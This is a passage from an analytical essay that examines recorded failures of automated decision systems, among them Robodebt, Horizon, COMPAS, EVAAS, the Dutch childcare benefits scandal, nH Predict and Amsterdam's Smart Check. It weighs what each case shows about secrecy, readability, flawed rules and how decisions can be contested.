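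Outcome rules are no easier to enforce. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly audit of how often the tools select people of each sex and ethnic group, and to publish the results. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because the law covers only tools that replace human discretion or substantially assist it, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools qualify. An employer can say that its recruiters make the real decisions, much as SCHUFA said the banks did.

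## What went wrong in recorded failures of automated decisions

Few audits are published, so most public knowledge of failed decision systems comes from lawsuits, official inquiries and journalism. These records help to test the four positions, because each position suggests a different cause of failure.

Four questions are worth asking of every case. Did anyone withhold information, as Pasquale would expect? Was the model itself unreadable, as the mismatch Burrell describes would suggest? Was the rule or its purpose wrong, which Kroll would check first? And could anyone contest or stop the system, which bears on Danaher's worry about participation?

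### Simple rules and ordinary software

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used a program, later nicknamed Robodebt, to recover benefits it thought it had overpaid. Claimants had to report their earnings for each fortnight, but the program checked these reports against tax records of their annual pay. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the program divided the annual figure by 26 and compared this average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the Department of Human Services invited them to show that they had not under-reported, and demanded repayment if they couldn't.

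Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no earnings. The program divides her A$13,000 by 26 and assigns A$500 to every fortnight. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$100 (a made-up rate), the program calculates an overpayment of A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 over the half-year. She owes nothing, but to prove it she needs old payslips, and the scheme went back as far as 2010–11.

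Mortgage Business, a trade publication, puts the unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion, raised against more than 400,000 people. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

In November 2014, before the scheme began, the Department of Social Services received legal advice that averaging "did not accord with legislation", as the law journal LSJ recounts. The proposal that ministers approved in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. The Ombudsman investigated in 2017 and concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully, and it resumed after a pause. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that one official intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal and that another intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It called both acts serious corrupt conduct and cleared four other people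 of corruption. It referred neither official for prosecution because key parts of the evidence were inadmissible in a criminal court.

People could contest their debts, and many won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme continued despite many tribunal decisions against averaging. Each decision applied only to the individual case, and the tribunal did not publish them, so each successful claimant cancelled only her own debt. The scheme ended in late 2019, after legal challenges in the Federal Court and advice from the Solicitor-General that parts of the averaging process broke social security law. In 2020 the government reduced all debts that relied on averaging to zero, according to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme.

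The Royal Commission recommended that government open its "business rules and algorithms" to independent experts, as Information Age reported. That is sensible, but it probably would not have stopped Robodebt, because critics had worked out the income averaging by the end of 2016 and the scheme still ran for almost three more years. Officials had withheld the legal advice, which mattered more than the formula. The case doesn't fit Danaher's trade-off between legitimacy and better results, since the program was faster than caseworkers but much less accurate.

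Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, was complicated but conventional software that programmers had written line by line. Fujitsu supplied it, and the Post Office installed it in branches from 1999. It recorded each sale and worked out how much cash the branch should hold. If the branch held less, the subpostmaster who ran it usually had to make up the difference. Bugs made Horizon show shortfalls that did not exist, and the Post Office treated many of them as theft.

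The Post Office and other authorities wrongfully prosecuted about 1,000 subpostmasters (The Independent, *The Post Office scandal in numbers*). The public inquiry found that the scandal may have led to more than 13 suicides (Morning Star, *Post Office Horizon scandal*, 2025). Its chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, concluded that some senior people had known the original version of the Horizon computer system could make errors. *Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* (Payne, 2025) quotes his finding that the Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

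Subpostmasters had little chance of proving that the Horizon accounting system was at fault. English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it was not, and defendants did not see Fujitsu's log of known errors. Fujitsu staff could also alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years. Helpline staff told many callers that nobody else was having the same problem.

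Investigators, prosecutors, magistrates and juries all considered the cases, and any of them could have rejected Horizon's figures. Most had no independent record of what the branch should have held, so they were in much the same position as a loan officer who sees only a score. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Sir Wyn's address after publishing Volume 1 of his final report* attributes the suffering to "misplaced reliance" on Horizon's accuracy.

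A group of 555 subpostmasters sued, and the court made the companies hand over the records, two decades after the first branches got the system. Expert witnesses on both sides could then find the faults. In December 2019 a High Court judge, with access to the error logs and the experts' evidence, ruled that bugs had caused false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal began to quash convictions in large numbers in 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

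### Secret scores

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two charges connected with a 2013 drive-by shooting. The report the judge read before sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool that rated him a high risk. The judge mentioned the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, arguing that he couldn't challenge the scores because the tool's developer, Northpointe, kept the formula a trade secret.

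In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Eric Loomis, who had challenged the use of a risk score from the COMPAS software in his sentencing. The court reasoned that he could check the information behind the score, which came from public records and his own answers, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it ruled that a score may not determine a sentence, and that judges must receive a written warning that the formula is secret and that some studies have questioned how it treats minorities.

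Checking the inputs to a score is less useful if the weights are secret. The law professor Rebecca Wexler described the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner who had an excellent record of rehabilitation but a high COMPAS score. After the parole board turned him down, he found that an officer had answered one question about him wrongly. He struggled to get anyone to act on the mistake because he couldn't show how much it had changed his score. If he had known the weights, as in the five-weight loan table, he could have calculated the difference in a minute.

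Secrecy did much less to protect COMPAS from statistical scrutiny. Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica did not need the formula to test the scores for *Machine Bias* (2016). They obtained the scores of the Florida defendants whom Dressel and Farid later studied, and checked who faced new charges within two years.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
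| Reoffended within two years | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Rated medium or high risk, among those who did not reoffend | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Rated low risk, among those who did reoffend | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Reoffended, among those rated medium or high risk | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica emphasised the second and third rows. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to get a medium or high rating. Northpointe cited the last row in reply, arguing that the score was not biased because a medium or high rating meant about the same thing for both groups.

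Both were right about the numbers, and the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed why they could hardly have agreed. Let *p* be the share of a group who reoffend, *m* the share of reoffenders whom the score misses, and *v* the share of the people it flags who do reoffend. In a group of *N* people, the score correctly flags *pN*(1 − *m*). These are a fraction *v* of everyone it flags, so it wrongly flags *pN*(1 − *m*)(1 − *v*)/*v*. Dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who did not reoffend gives

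false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

The figures give a false positive rate of about 45% for Black defendants and about 24% for white defendants, as ProPublica found. If *p* differs between two groups, a score that makes any mistakes can't have the same *v*, *m* and false positive rate for both. To cut the false positive rate for Black defendants to 23.5% while keeping *v* at 63%, Northpointe's score would have had to miss 62% of the Black defendants who reoffended, instead of 28%. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a closely related result at about the same time.

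The proof applies equally to a secret formula, a published one and a judge's intuition. Disclosure would have helped Rodríguez, but it couldn't have settled which kind of fairness Florida should prefer. The proof also takes *p*, the measured rate of reoffending in each group, as given. The data record new charges, not new crimes, so if the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in *p* is a measurement error. The secrecy brought defendants little gain in accuracy, since a rule with two features predicted reoffending about as well as the secret formula.

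Teachers in Houston did better in court than Loomis had. Their school district used EVAAS, a score from the software company SAS that estimated how much each teacher had raised pupils' test results compared with other teachers. The district could dismiss teachers for low scores. SAS treated its code as a trade secret, the district didn't check the scores, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce them.

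According to the district's own guidance, correcting one teacher's data meant rerunning the analysis for the whole district, because the scores were relative. That would cost money and might change everyone else's score. A teacher who found even a simple mistake therefore had no realistic way to get it corrected.

In May 2017 a federal judge rejected several of the teachers' arguments but allowed a trial on their claim that the district was denying them due process because they had no meaningful way to verify their scores. He did not think SAS had to publish anything, writing that if a public body can't fairly dismiss people with a secret formula, the remedy is to end the policy. The parties settled that October, and the district agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers as long as the teachers could not verify them.

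The results probably differed largely because the scores carried different weight. Loomis's judge could point to his criminal record and the facts of the offence, but in Houston a teacher could lose her job over a low score. EVAAS was a complicated statistical model whose general method was described in published papers. It is hard to say how much of the model would have remained opaque to a statistician with the code, because the dispute never reached that question.

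### Learned models

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is often cited as an example of algorithmic discrimination. From 2013, the tax authority used a model trained on past applications to score claims for the risk of error or fraud, and officials checked those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) criticised the model for counting a lack of Dutch citizenship as a risk factor. According to Amnesty, the official who reviewed a claim received no information about why the model had given it a high score.

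The worst harm came after a claim was picked out. Under the authority's reading of the law, parents who had failed to pay or document a small part of their own share of childcare costs could have to repay the whole year's benefit. For example, a family that received €12,000 and couldn't prove it had paid the last €300 of its share could owe the full €12,000. The authority also treated many parents as fraudsters and refused them ordinary repayment plans. Tens of thousands of families suffered, and some lost their homes.

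A better model would have selected different families for the same process. A special anti-fraud team selected many of the victims without the model, by investigating everyone who used a suspect childcare agency. People wrote the repayment rule that applied to both groups, and the Netherlands' highest administrative court upheld it until October 2019.

The authority also withheld information. When parents asked for their files, some received pages that officials had almost completely blacked out. One of the authority's lawyers warned in a 2017 memo that it had treated a group of parents unlawfully and should compensate them, but the memo did not become public until 2020. Journalists, lawyers and a few members of parliament kept asking questions. A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned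 the next month.

Much less is certain about nH Predict, a program made by naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth. It compares a patient leaving hospital with similar past patients and estimates how long they will need to stay in a nursing facility. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, recounts the case of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family disagreed with the decision to stop and paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died.

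Lokken's estate and other patients or their families say that UnitedHealth used the program in place of doctors to cut off care, and that it threatened to dismiss employees who departed from the predictions. Potter, a critic of the industry, cites internal documents that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of their predicted length. UnitedHealth denies the central allegation. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a planning aid. The company says that care coordinators can approve care but not refuse it, and that only its medical directors, who are doctors, issue denials, without relying on the program.

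Even by the company's account, coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs to be in the facility. A short prediction could therefore lead to an early review, at which the patient may lose coverage. The prediction could affect who gets a denial and when, though that wouldn't prove that the program decided anything.

Many reports say that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. That figure comes from the lawsuit, which alleges that patients who appealed denials won about 90% of the time. Only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and nobody would know how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so the true error rate could be far below 90%, but the figure suggests that thousands of patients might have won if they had appealed. A US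 Senate report found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began to use naviHealth and the program. That is consistent with the allegation, but the increase could also be due to naviHealth's staff and procedures, which arrived at the same time as its software.

The families also allege that UnitedHealth answered successful appeals with new denials, and paid the few claims that neared the final stage of appeal so that none reached a court. In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the judge assumed these allegations were true in order to decide whether the case could continue, and excused the families from finishing the appeals process. He dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. Two contract claims survived because UnitedHealth had promised in its own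 documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The case therefore depends on who made the decisions, and the model's accuracy is secondary.

In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), a magistrate judge told UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve, whether they designed it to replace doctors, and how the company's AI review board oversaw it. She did not require the source code, the data or the rules. What she required very closely matches Kroll's intensional understanding. However, the ruling covers only what is relevant to the contract claims, and finding out whether the program misjudged Lokken's recovery would require more.

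No court has yet decided whether nH Predict took the place of doctors. In its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the US District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the families until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent all affected patients, and expected the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. Those dates may slip because, according to the court's *Minute Entry* (2026), the magistrate judge extended one deadline in September and told both sides to propose changes to the others.

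Language models are newer, and public inquiries usually take years, so there is little on record about them. In one well-documented case, ProPublica reported in 2025 that the Trump administration's cost-cutting team had used a program to pick out contracts that the US Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The program sent the text of each contract to a language model with written instructions, and flagged more than 2,000. It valued over a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000.

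Reporters obtained the program's code and its instructions to the model and showed them to experts. The program gave the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract. The model had to judge whether a service was essential, but the instructions didn't explain how the department worked. Researchers can't fully trace how a language model turns a contract into a verdict, but a careful reader could see from the page or two of plain English instructions why these verdicts would be bad.

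### An open model that the city dropped

Amsterdam tried to avoid nearly all of these mistakes. City staff already screened welfare applications and sent doubtful ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements and visit people at home. The city wanted a model called Smart Check to do the screening with fewer investigations, less bias and a higher share of suspicions that proved justified. It listed the project in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register. When journalists asked for the code and documents, the city sent them at once.

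Amsterdam's welfare fraud model was an explainable boosting machine, a type of additive model that people can read. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the fullest account of the project, says the model used 15 features and flagged applicants who scored above 0.56. None of the features was gender, ethnicity or nationality, so a reader could have examined every feature's curve without finding any mention of them.

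The city then ran the model on recent applications, without consequences for the applicants, and had staff check the people it flagged. Applicants without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The features had evidently acted as proxies for nationality. Counting the model's mistakes revealed this problem, which reading the model had not.

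To correct the bias, the developers retrained the model with more weight on past cases of Western applicants whose files had needed investigation and non-Western applicants whose files had not, and less on the others. On the test data, this removed most of the gap between the two groups. But the gap widened for full-time parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often than other people. The difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also grew when measured by the share of flagged people who had done nothing wrong. Lighthouse Reports points out that the fairness standards conflict when the true rates differ between groups, as they did for COMPAS.

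In the summer of 2023 the city tried the new version on real applications, and the bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than other applicants, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and investigators were barely more likely to find something wrong than before. The city shelved the model that November.

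The training data caused part of the problem. More than half of its past cases were labelled "investigation worthy", but staff normally flagged only about 7% of people. Suppose scores were accurate for a half-and-half mixture. A score at the cut-off of 0.56 then means odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or about 1.27 to 1. If only 7% of real applicants needed investigating, the odds before any evidence would be 0.07 to 0.93, or about 0.075 to 1. Multiplying the two gives about 0.096 to 1, so an applicant at the cut-off would have about a 9% chance of needing investigation, not 56%. These assumptions are simplified, but they show how a cut-off that seems reasonable in training can flag far too many people in use. Lighthouse Reports also thinks the cut-off was too low, and says a higher one would have fixed the over-flagging but not the new bias.

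The labels had a deeper flaw because they recorded caseworkers' judgments of whether a file was worth investigating, which the city admitted were partly subjective. The city also could not fully reproduce its own earlier results when the journalists asked it to. Kroll would count this against the city despite its openness.

Smart Check suggests that a readable model is not necessarily fair or effective. It is much stronger evidence for the value of testing models before use. Amsterdam found the first bias before it harmed any applicant and ended the live trial within months, whereas Robodebt lasted more than four years. But dropping the model did not give applicants a fair process, because women were more likely than men to be wrongly investigated under the old screening by staff.

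### Comparing the causes

| Case | Did anyone withhold information? | Was the model itself unreadable? | Was the rule or purpose wrong? | Could anyone contest or stop it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robodebt | Yes, the legal advice | No | Yes, averaging was inaccurate and unlawful | Individuals won, but the scheme went on for years |
| Horizon | Yes, known bugs and remote access | No, experts found the faults | Yes, the Post Office treated faulty figures as proof | Only after a group lawsuit |
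| COMPAS | Yes, the formula | Unknown | Disputed, because fairness standards conflict | Loomis could check his inputs but lost |
| Houston teachers | Yes, the code | Unknown | Disputed | No practical way to correct a score until the lawsuit |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Yes, files and an internal warning | It was for officials; for experts, unclear | Yes, ruinous repayments and use of nationality | Courts upheld the rule until 2019 |
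| nH Predict | Yes, and the code is still secret | Unknown | Alleged, and not yet decided | Appeals often succeed but are rare; lawsuit continues |
| Smart Check | No | No | Partly, with subjective labels and a low cut-off | The city tested it and stopped it |

Somebody withheld important information in six of the seven cases, which supports Pasquale's account, but that information often wasn't the algorithm. In the two largest scandals with simple software, officials or managers concealed reasons to doubt the system, and the Dutch authority did something similar. Kroll's account fits at least as well, since a review of the requirements and a modest test would have exposed Robodebt's averaging before the first letter went out. Danaher's concern about participation also has support, though mostly from cases where the public could have understood the rule but had no power to change it.

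None of the seven cases shows that a model was beyond the understanding of experts with full access, but this does not mean that such models rarely cause harm. These cases came to light because somebody could find the fault, and that may be much harder with a model nobody can read. Suppose readable and unreadable systems each cause 100 serious failures, and outsiders uncover 50 of the readable systems' failures but only five of the others. Unreadable systems would then account for 9% of the failures on public record, though they caused half of all failures. There may also be some bias the other way, because journalists are keener to investigate an AI model than a spreadsheet.

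Recorded failures are also likely to over-represent mistakes about the past compared with wrong predictions, even though learned models mostly make predictions. The student in the Robodebt example knew that she had had no job, and the subpostmasters knew that they hadn't taken the money, so they could be certain the system was wrong without knowing how it worked. A borrower whom a model wrongly expects to default can't be certain that the model is wrong, and neither can a defendant with a high risk score.

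Outsiders can detect unfairness between groups without knowing how a model works if they obtain data on its outcomes. Sweden's social insurance agency used machine learning to choose people for fraud investigations and would not explain how the model worked. Reporters obtained data on its results and found in 2024 that it disproportionately flagged some groups, including women and people with foreign backgrounds. The agency stopped using the model after the data protection authority intervened, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model*. Errors that affect scattered individuals leave no such pattern, so the biggest gap in the record is probably errors of this kind made by opaque models.

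Even failures that anyone could have found may stay hidden. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run the code to test whether its welfare fraud model flagged vulnerable groups too often. France's benefits agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. In *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, Feathers (2023) explains that reporters could examine Rotterdam's model partly because officials accidentally sent them key information.
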